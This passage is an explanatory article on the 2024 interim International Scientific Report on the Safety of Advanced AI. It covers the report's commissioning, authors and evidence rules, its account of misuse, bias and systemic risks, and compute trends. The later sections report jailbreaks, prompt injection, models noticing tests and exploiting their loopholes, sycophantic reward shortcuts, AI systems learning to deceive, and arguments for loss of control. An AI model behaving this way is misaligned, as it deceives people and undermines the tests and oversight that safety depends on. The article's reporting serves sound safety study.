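# The Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (May 2024)

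## Who commissioned and wrote the report, and what it covered

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and the UK government published it on 17 May 2024, days before an international AI summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. No earlier assessment of AI safety had such a panel. The writers collected and compared other researchers' findings and ran no experiments of their own. Many of the largest questions had no settled answer, so the writers recorded the disagreement.

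### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, proposed the report shortly before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Hindu reported that Sunak planned to ask the governments attending to establish a global panel of experts, which would publish a "State of AI Science" report. The governments agreed. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. He also said that every country had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio would be chair.

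The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement from the same day, sets out the terms. Bengio was to review the latest research on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the time. The report would summarise existing work and identify research priorities, but make no policy or regulatory recommendations. It was due before the next summit, about six months later.

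The statement introduced Bengio as a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Bengio had also just reviewed the UK government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Three of that paper's other reviewers, Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid, later became senior advisers to the new report.

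In February 2024 the UK government dropped the "State of the Science" name, announced the advisory panel and confirmed a plan for two publications, the first for the Seoul summit and the second for a later summit in France (*International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*). National leaders met online for the Seoul summit on 21 May and ministers met in person the next day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Bengio's blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) gives 22 May as the delivery date. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative noted the publication in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and looked forward to the final version. The full edition came out in January 2025, and another followed in 2026.

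### Who did what

Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the lead writer in a group of sixteen. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes. They included Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Stephen Casper of MIT, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing power and data. Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's institute, was the scientific coordinator.

Twenty-six senior advisers gave the writers direction and comments. Bengio chose people who disagree with one another. Stuart Russell of Berkeley has warned for years that humans could lose control of advanced AI, while Narayanan of Princeton is a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. The advisers also included Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Christiano moved to the US AI Safety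 Institute and Pascale Fung to Meta around this time, and the contributor list records that both advised before they moved.

The Expert Advisory Panel had 32 members, one each for the 30 countries, the EU and the UN. They advised on the report's scope at the start and later commented on the full draft. Many held government posts. The UK nominated its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. China nominated an academic, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

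In a closing note, Bengio explains that the team excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. But Japan's nominee to the panel was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group, and the Philippines nominated Dominic Ligot of the company CirroLytix, so "no industry input" describes the writing and senior advisory groups better than the whole project. The exception is probably minor, because neither company was among the leading developers of the models under review.

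A secretariat of UK officials, hosted by the government's AI Safety Institute, ran the administration together with Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the procedures published by the UK government, sets out the secretariat's duties. The officials collected the panel's comments, coordinated the resulting edits, and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers.

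The procedures gave Bengio, as chair, final authority over the report's scope, choice of writers and content, including its wording. He decided where the panel could not agree, and a member who still objected could ask for a note of dissent in the report, as the Irish member did. The writers state that they collectively had full discretion over the content, and Bengio writes in the foreword that the UK government had agreed to their "complete independence". That independence applied to the text, while the government commissioned the project, staffed the secretariat and held the copyright.

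According to the disclaimer at the front, the report does not represent the views of any government that supported the work, any individual writer or adviser, or even Bengio, who has "ultimate responsibility" for it. That makes sense for a synthesis, since a fair summary of a divided field will include positions its editor rejects. The countries listed supported the making of the report and nominated advisers to it, but they did not sign up to its findings. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), opens with "new research supported by over 30 nations", but the report summarizes existing research.

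### The rules of evidence

AI research moves faster than journals do, so the writers admitted work that had not passed peer review. In exchange they committed themselves to citing only high-quality sources. Bengio and the writing group give six criteria for quality:

- The work is an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages comprehensively with the existing literature, credits the work of others and interprets it accurately.
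- It discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of methods critically.
- It highlights its methodological limitations.
- It has been influential in the scientific community.

They do not explain how many of these criteria a source must meet, and some of the citations plainly miss several. They cite Google's launch announcement for the amount of code that Gemini 1.5 could process at once. Their figure for the largest publicly reported training run comes from a web page of Inflection AI, the company that did the training. Companies rarely discuss objections to their own claims in such product announcements. Often, though, only the developers had the information, so there was nothing else to cite.

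The report puts an asterisk on a citation if an AI company published the source, or if the source is a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) and at least half of its authors work for an AI company. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 has an asterisk. A citation without one may still be a company's account of its own model. OpenAI's paper on the earlier model GPT-3 has no asterisk because it appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference, and Google DeepMind's paper on the protein model AlphaFold 3 has none because it appeared in *Nature*.

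The rules also give little guidance on how to grade evidence once the report includes it. Bengio acknowledges this in his closing note, saying that the next edition should in some cases be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research is, given its methods.

### General-purpose AI, models and systems

The Bletchley mandate was about frontier AI, but the writers chose the term "general-purpose AI" and based their definition on a distinction between models and systems. An AI model is the mathematical core, or "engine", of an application. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface and content filters, to make something useful to people. In their example, the ChatGPT app is a system and GPT-4 is the model inside it.

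A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system is general-purpose if it runs on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one. A customer-service bot built by adapting GPT-4 therefore counts as general-purpose, even though it does only one job.

The variety of tasks may also lie within a single field. Bengio and the other writers count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, so a model need not handle language to qualify. But they focused mostly on systems at least as capable as the best of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. This focus is close to what the Bletchley governments had meant by frontier AI.

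General-purpose AI doesn't have to be nearly as capable as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future system that would equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Systems that fit the definition of general-purpose AI already existed in 2024.

### What the writers left out, and the six chapters

The report's largest omission is narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task or a few very similar ones. The report acknowledges that narrow AI can cause serious harm, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and bad medical recommendations, and it uses evidence from narrow AI in places. It excludes the subject because time was short and because researchers understood the risks of general-purpose AI less well. It also excludes military uses, including autonomous weapons, on the grounds that other international forums deal with them.

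Bengio writes that the report makes no policy recommendations, "as requested". The writers also did not examine how regulation might change the pace of AI development, or attempt a full account of AI's benefits. They reached no overall verdict on open-source models, whose developers release the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3. They mention only that such releases have advantages and disadvantages for safety and that scientists are debating them.

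The report has six chapters. The first is an introduction that sets the scope. The second explains how developers build general-purpose AI, what it could do in 2024 and how quickly it might improve. The third covers methods of assessment, such as benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and audits. It also discusses how little anyone understands about the inner workings of models. The fourth divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses conditions that make several risks worse at once, such as competitive pressure on companies to release products quickly. The fifth covers technical ways to reduce the risks, from training methods to monitoring and privacy protection, and the sixth is a short conclusion.

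### What the models of May 2024 could do

To show the pace of progress, the Interim Report compares recent models with GPT-2, the most advanced language model of 2019, which could not reliably write a coherent paragraph and sometimes failed to count to ten. Five years later, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra could hold long conversations, translate between languages, summarise long documents and score highly on university entrance exams. Most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could help programmers and write short programs, converse fluently over several turns, and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science.

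Most also agreed that it could not reliably avoid false statements, develop entirely novel complex ideas, or perform useful physical work through a robot, such as household chores.

Between these two lists lay a large area where experts disagreed about whether a model had a skill at all. The writers handled it by pairing each skill with a matching weakness:

| Skill | What models could do | Where they fell short |
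| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Recall a wide range of facts from the public internet | Missed subtle factual differences and contradicted themselves |
| Creativity | Produce new text and images | Invented citations, biographies and facts |
| Common-sense reasoning | Work through fairly complex problems step by step | Could reach a right answer without identifying the causes behind it |
| Formal reasoning | Solve some problems in mathematics, programming and science, especially with tools and several attempts | Theory suggested limits on combining many steps of reasoning; the practical importance was unclear |
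| Forecasting | Match the combined accuracy of expert forecasters on some questions, when a search system supplied information | Showed limited ability to form entirely new concepts |
| Simulation | Control 25 characters in a virtual town in a fairly human way | Could not yet control physical robots effectively |

Some of the models' failures were unlike human ones. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" would not automatically be able to answer who the ninth chancellor was. According to the report, experts generally agreed that the models fell short of human-level reasoning, but they disagreed sharply about how quickly that might change.

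A snapshot like this is less firm than it looks, because nobody observes a capability directly. Researchers generalise from what a model does in the situations they try. Their estimates can be too low. After release, for example, users found that some models solved more problems when prompted to think step by step. Estimates can also be too high, as when a model does well on a test and then fails on a slightly different version of it. And some of the most impressive results came from the developers. The writers report that Claude 3 approached the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but they cite Anthropic's own documentation of the model, marked with an asterisk.

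## Documented harms, experiments and technical safeguards

The interim report groups the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm arises. Malicious use risks come from people who intend harm, such as fraudsters. Malfunction risks arise without the user intending harm, and systemic risks result from wide adoption across society. The report defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but found existing methods too immature to estimate either well. It also notes that some of the malicious uses it lists may not be serious risks at present. The strength of the evidence varies widely within each class. The evidence for loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction risk, is mostly theory and expert opinion.

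### Fraud and fake content

The evidence of malicious use was firmest for fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of a person). Language models help criminals write large numbers of phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, and tailor them to each victim. The models also correct language errors that spam filters might catch. Image generators let people make pornography of a former partner or a child from ordinary photographs.

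The report's statistical evidence is weaker than its individual cases. The report cites a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" in a sample of email accounts between January and February 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading quickly. The source is marked with an asterisk, which the report uses for company publications, and the timing alone cannot establish that ChatGPT caused the rise.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found many more cases. Executives had transferred millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people had sent money to fraudsters posing as relatives. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. In one experiment, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But most of the evidence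 on how often such harms occur still came from incident databases, where counts can rise because of more harm or just more reporting.

The interim report discusses watermarking as a safeguard against fake content. A developer builds a faint pattern into everything a model produces, such as tiny changes to the pixels of an image or a slight bias towards certain words in a text. People do not notice the pattern, but a detection program can find it. Moderately skilled users can remove it, and according to the report, a perfect defence against removal is probably impossible. The report compares watermarks to fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can easily avoid leaving them. Camera makers could instead mark genuine recordings, though this would require new hardware and software.

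Other detectors work without a watermark, by estimating how likely a model was to have produced a given text or picture. They raise false alarms on common phrases and famous objects because models memorise these from their training data. Results were still poor by 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Detection also doesn't undo the harm caused by sexual images of children.

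### Persuasion

The report cited experiments on disinformation but little evidence from actual campaigns. AI-written political messages shifted readers' opinions somewhat, and conversation with a model appeared to be more persuasive. In one study, people debated either another person or a model over several rounds, and the model was as persuasive as the humans. In another, a model argued for three turns against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. Reported belief fell by 15–20%, and the effect lasted for up to two months.

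The conspiracy study is good evidence that a chatbot can change beliefs people care about. Bengio and colleagues report 2,190 participants, a large number for work of this kind. But the model was arguing against false beliefs, so the facts supported its case. The experiment does not show whether a model could implant a false belief equally well, and researchers had not settled that question by the end of 2025.

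Evidence that AI can persuade volunteers in an experiment does not show that it can sway an election. The interim report states that deepfakes had appeared in several national campaigns, but that there was little scientific evidence about their effect. Some experts argued that fake content was already cheap to produce and that distributing it was the hard part. Later findings mostly fit that view. A study with almost 77,000 participants found that conversations with models moved opinions on policy by about 12 percentage points. Outside the laboratory, though, AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the material, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated.

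### Cyber-attacks

By May 2024 researchers had shown that models could solve basic security exercises and hack a highly insecure website on their own. In an example illustrated in the Interim Report, a novice gives the model security textbooks and a target, and the model tries one attack after another until something works. Models could not carry out tasks with many steps, which require longer planning, so the report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated attacks. It forecast that the technology would also help defenders by cutting the time needed to find and fix flaws. However, attackers can still exploit a flaw in any system whose owner has not installed the fix.

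This judgment became outdated sooner than most. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was strong evidence by the end of 2025 that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions.

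As of December 2025, nobody had reported a real attack that an AI system ran from start to finish. Systems still lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. It was also unclear whether AI had made attacks more frequent, since better detection would also raise the number of known attacks.

Developers respond by closing the accounts of known attackers and running classifiers, programs that flag requests for malware. Attackers can escape both by downloading an open-source model and running it on their own machines. Strict filters can also block defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers.

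### Biological weapons

The report's evidence on biological risks came from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a potentially harmful task with and without an AI system. Few such studies existed, and the report concluded that they gave no clear evidence that AI added to the danger already posed by the internet. Two studies from early 2024 show how far such a conclusion can be relied on.

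OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the written answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students.

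Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both. But a trial with 100 people could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it could have missed a moderate one.

RAND, a US research organisation, asked teams to plan an attack with or without a language model, and experts scored the plans for feasibility. It found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. According to a forum post about the study, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, the experts judged none of the plans viable, with or without AI. This is reassuring about those teams and models, but it is weaker evidence about a more capable group that needed help with one or two steps. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both conclusions may be overstated because the experiments tested planning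 and access to information but not laboratory work.

The interim report also noted that no study had examined whether models help people with practical laboratory tasks. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, for lack of research.

By the end of 2025 the evidence was mixed but more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report a newer uplift study in which models without safeguards gave substantially more help on stand-in tasks than the internet alone. In another test, a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic described this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence of danger. Experts still disagreed about how much the need for equipment, materials and practical skill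 would hold novices back.

The interim report discusses unlearning, in which developers retrain a model or edit its internal parameters so that it can no longer produce what it learned about a dangerous subject such as biological weapons. If this worked fully, no prompt could bring the knowledge back, because the model would no longer have it. In practice, the knowledge often resurfaces when someone asks in another language or trains the model a little further. Unlearning can also damage related, useful knowledge. Researchers had not made it robust by 2026. Bengio and colleagues also describe barriers outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

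### Overstated abilities and bias

A product can also cause harm because people overestimate what it can do. The interim report's main example is GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated exam. Its ranking fell substantially when other researchers changed the test conditions or compared it with people who had passed at the first attempt. A percentile depends on the comparison group, so the reported figure was a poor guide to legal skill. Some lawyers relied on the model in real cases and faced severe professional consequences for its errors, including inaccurate citations.

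Developers reduce such fabrications by training models to be truthful or letting them look up facts in a database before they answer. Fabrications had generally become less common by 2026, but Bengio and colleagues concluded that no combination of methods gave the reliability that critical fields require. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

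Bias had been documented for longer, much of it in narrow AI. Researchers had found racial bias in commercial facial recognition and in systems that underestimated the medical needs of patients from minority groups. Language models repeated false ideas about race and medicine and produced sexist stereotypes. One cause is the training data, which is mostly in English and leaves out much of the world's culture. Another is the human feedback developers use to improve models, which reflects the views of the people who give it.

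Developers can try to reduce bias by adding examples of under-represented groups to the data, rewarding fairer answers during training, or screening the finished model's outputs. The interim report describes the problem as unsolved, partly because fairness has several definitions. One requires that similar people receive similar treatment, and another that outcomes or error rates match across groups. Mathematical results suggest that, under reasonable assumptions, a system cannot satisfy every definition at once. COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against African Americans by some measures and not by others. Some researchers reply that in practice a system can nearly satisfy several definitions with little loss of accuracy.

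Attempts to correct bias can also cause errors. Google's Gemini produced pictures of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure diversity without anticipating requests for historical images.

### Jobs, energy and other systemic risks

The interim report includes an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These include jobs that AI would automate and jobs in which it would make workers more productive, so the estimate is not a forecast of unemployment. The share is higher in advanced economies because more people there do mental work.

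Measured effects on work were smaller and mixed. Consultants, programmers and customer-support staff did better work or worked faster with AI. Freelance writers and editors lost work and income after ChatGPT was released. Bengio and colleagues still found no effect on total employment by the end of 2025, but did find some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

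For energy, the writers worked an example. The largest training runs of 2023 used about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. On Nvidia's H100 chips, at 1,400 watts each including cooling, this takes around 40 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. The writers then let consumption triple every year until the end of the decade:

40 GWh × 3⁷ ≈ 87,500 GWh, or roughly 90 terawatt-hours (TWh)

A single training run would then use more than half the electricity that all US data centres consumed in 2022. The tripling roughly matches the report's other figures. Computing power for training was growing about fourfold a year and energy efficiency by 26%, which implies that consumption grew about 3.2-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.26). But the result depends heavily on that rate. If consumption only doubled each year, the final figure would be about 5 TWh. The calculation therefore shows what would happen if the trend continued,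 and is much weaker evidence than the measured share of electricity used by data centres, which was 1–1.5% worldwide. The climate effect also depends on the source of the power.

The remaining systemic risks get less space:

- **Market concentration:** Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it. If many banks or hospitals rely on the same model, one flaw could disrupt them all at once.
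- **The global AI divide:** Research and development is concentrated in a few Western countries and China, while poorer countries often lack computing power, reliable electricity and trained staff.
- **Privacy:** Researchers have extracted personal information from models' training data. The technical protections tend to reduce accuracy and do not yet scale to the largest models.
- **Copyright:** Developers train on protected works, often without consent, and the law differs between countries. Fear of lawsuits discourages them from disclosing their data.

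### What tests can and cannot show

Developers mostly assess models with benchmarks. The scores are easy to compare, but a model's training data may have included the answers, and some benchmarks contain wrong answers. Comparisons with people can also be unreliable. For example, the "human performance" figure for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, came from one graduate student.

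In red-teaming, testers can adapt their attacks as they learn how a system behaves. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. Failing to find an attack is weak evidence that the system is safe, since developers' own red teams missed many of the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) that users found after release.

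Audits examine how a company built a system as well as what the system produces. Audits of training data have found copyrighted works and child abuse images, and the *New York Times* relied on one in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But auditors who can only send a system questions and read its answers cannot inspect its parameters, and many companies also keep their data and methods secret.

Testing before release had become less reliable by 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

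### Why no method could prove a system safe

The Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI concluded that existing methods could reduce risk but could not prove a system safe. Developers could not ensure that a system would avoid even one specific, plainly harmful behaviour in every situation they could foresee.

Nobody can write down exactly what a model should do, so developers ask people to rate its answers and train it to earn high ratings. But approval is only a stand-in for usefulness, and chatbots trained this way sometimes agree with a user's mistaken opinion because users like agreement.

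Adversarial training addresses misuse more directly. Developers write prompts that make a model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. This has become a standard method, but it generally requires an example of each kind of failure, and there are far too many possible prompts to search. In 2024 attackers could usually find a new way around the safeguards with low to moderate effort. Attacks have since become harder, but Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces sometimes still worked.

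Interpretability research tries to identify what the parts of a network compute, so that researchers do not have to depend on examples. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, but a model's abilities emerge from training, so no design explains them. By 2024 researchers had explained very small networks doing very simple tasks. For large models, their techniques sometimes gave convincing but false explanations, and there was no objective standard to check them against. In 2025 Anthropic began to examine its models' internals as part of its safety assessments, but such methods remained uncommon.

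A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible input. Nobody could produce one for a large model in 2024, and this was still true as of the 2026 review. Even a proof would hold only if the model were used under the conditions the proof assumed.

The Interim International Scientific Report draws ideas from other industries that manage risk without complete proof of safety. US nuclear operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Makers of aircraft and medical devices write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a product stays within the regulator's limits. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. For AI, however, the arguments would rest on the same imperfect tests, and the regulator would need enough expertise to notice when a safety case omits a danger.

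The practical advice was to use several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but far more get through if both filters tend to miss the same attacks. By 2026 developers increasingly combined safety training with separate filters on user requests and model responses. The success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high when attackers had ten tries.

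## Trend data, theory and expert opinion on future progress and loss of control

The safeguards available in May 2024 were imperfect, so it mattered how quickly models would outgrow them. Bengio and the writing group had measurements of past progress, at least, and traced it mostly to scaling (training models with more data and computing power, or "compute") and partly to better training methods. The table gives their estimates of yearly growth, with each rate compounded over three years in the last column.

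| Per model | Growth per year | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used in training | 4x | 64x |
| Size of the training dataset | 2.5x | about 16x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x | about 3x to 27x |
| Energy used by the chips in training | 3x | 27x |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x | about 2x |

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance developers get from a fixed amount of compute. In language modelling, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 onwards.

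Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. From the early 2010s, the average compute for notable models doubled roughly every six months, or quadrupled every year. At that rate, it would grow about 67-million-fold in thirteen years. The interim report also gives a ten-billion-fold increase between 2010 and 2023, which is larger because it compares an average model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2023.

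Developers achieved most of this growth by spending more. Over fifteen years, the compute that a dollar could buy rose only 50- to 200-fold. If a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year while training compute quadruples, spending has to roughly triple every year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1).

### The projection for the end of 2026

The writers projected that, if the trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023. Three years of fourfold growth gives a figure inside that range:

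4 × 4 × 4 = 64

According to the interim report, if recent trends continue, some general-purpose AI models will be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the most compute-intensive models of 2023, or growth of about 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold a year. Training methods would also become 3 to 20 times more efficient. Together, these gains would be equivalent to using 120 to 2,000 times the compute at 2023 efficiency. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about efficiency.

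The projection is hard to check, partly because its starting point is unclear. Starting from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the report's energy calculation gives 2 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest run with a publicly reported budget used only 10²⁵ FLOP, and starting from there gives 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, which does not overlap with the first range.

Secrecy also makes the projection harder to test. Compute estimates for recent undisclosed models such as GPT-4 may be wrong by a factor of five, according to the interim report. An estimate for a 2026 model with the same margin of error could not distinguish 40-fold growth from 100-fold growth. There is much better evidence about what the models can do, but it tests the projection only indirectly.

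According to the interim report, shortages of data, chips, energy or capital might stop the growth. Some researchers expected a shortage of good online text to slow scaling by 2030. Developers could train on the same text repeatedly, and four passes were worth roughly as much as four times the data, though further passes helped less. They could also add other material, such as computer code, or use text written by AI, though AI-written text might amplify a model's biases.

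A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so supply responds slowly, although a rich company could still buy a larger share of the world's chips. A compute provider had just bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt power supply, which the report estimates could power a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. The largest technology companies also had enough cash to scale up the latest runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At fourfold growth a year, that money would last three to five years.

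On these figures, energy and capital were more likely to be constraints after 2026 than before. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected growth in training compute to slow in the following years (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

### Scaling laws

The evidence that more compute makes models better comes from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its training compute, amount of training data and number of parameters.

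The usual measure of performance is loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss on that token is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of one half gives 0.7. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. As training grows, this average falls along a smooth curve, usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the avoidable loss. OpenAI and Google used such curves to plan GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. But the curves summarize experiments, so there is no mathematical guarantee that they hold for models larger than those already tested.

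Average loss is also a poor measure of any one skill. A model may get much better at arithmetic while its average loss hardly changes, because little of the text contains sums. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. For example, language models above a certain size became able to add large numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step.

The way researchers score a task may partly explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly in 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds in 35%, and at 99% in 90%. Steady progress on the steps looks like a leap if the test counts only final answers. Some abilities do appear more gradually when researchers use continuous scores, so they may be easier to predict than they seemed. In May 2024 nobody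 knew how far in advance such predictions would work.

A few abilities got worse as models grew. For example, when asked to complete a well-known phrase with a new ending, larger models were more likely to repeat the ending they had memorised. Some of these declines may reverse at still larger sizes. A developer can forecast a model's average loss quite well and still not know whether the model will have a particular dangerous skill, which is a practical problem for safety.

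### Would scaling be enough?

Experts drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some thought recent models had made real progress in understanding and reasoning. They argued that with much more compute and perhaps moderate innovations, developers could build systems that match or surpass people on most cognitive tasks.

Others thought that deep learning, the method behind all these models, lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to form abstractions from a few examples, and flexible "world models", internal representations that let a system predict what would happen in unfamiliar circumstances. In their view, supplying these would take conceptual breakthroughs rather than more compute. Such breakthroughs are rare, and the industry might need years to adopt one because its hardware and habits are built around existing methods.

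The Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI does not choose between these views. It records support for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress, a range so wide that almost no outcome could contradict it, though the individual positions are easier to test.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues introduced a measure that is easier to interpret than most benchmark scores. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and used those times to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. METR, the evaluation organisation where they did the work, has since updated the estimates.

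In early 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of compute spending. In July, according to Business Standard (2026), a UN scientific panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, or growing about three- to eightfold a year.

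Time horizons are a limited measure because a model still fails half the tasks at the length of its horizon, and the estimates depend on which tasks are used. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in its 2026 update, its estimate of the pace of progress rose considerably. METR reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with results and found that forecasters had mostly expected less progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030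 was a serious possibility, but the errors in the review include Todd's own figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, which were also too low.

The most aggressive forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace in their first assessment and about 75% by July 2026.

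Progress has therefore been faster than the sceptics expected. Todd attributes the gains to larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model works on an answer, and software that lets models act as agents. These all extend deep learning, as the optimists had expected, without the kind of breakthrough the sceptics thought necessary. The sceptics may still be right that the models reason differently from people, but if so, this did not hold back progress as they had predicted.

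### AI agents and the case for concern

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human involvement. A chatbot might write a program for someone to check and run, while an agent writes it, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. In 2024, agents could do many simple tasks but were unreliable at tasks with many steps. But they were improving quickly. Within months, accuracy rose to 2.2 times that of strong systems built on GPT-4 on a difficult benchmark for general problem-solving, and to 7.1 times on one for software engineering.

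Companies want agents because removing people from work makes it faster and cheaper, but this also removes some oversight. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Bengio named agents as a key emerging risk because they could now run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another.

Decades ago, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote about losing control of intelligent machines. The interim report defines loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system, even when it is clearly causing harm. The case that this could happen combines three arguments, which are not equally well supported.

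The first concerns objectives and had the most evidence in 2024. A system may find a way to earn its reward without doing what its developers wanted, as chatbots do when they agree with a user's mistakes. More capable systems can find more of these shortcuts, so the problem could grow as systems improve. The Interim Report also mentions case studies in which AI systems learned to deceive others because it helped them achieve a goal, although nobody had told them to.

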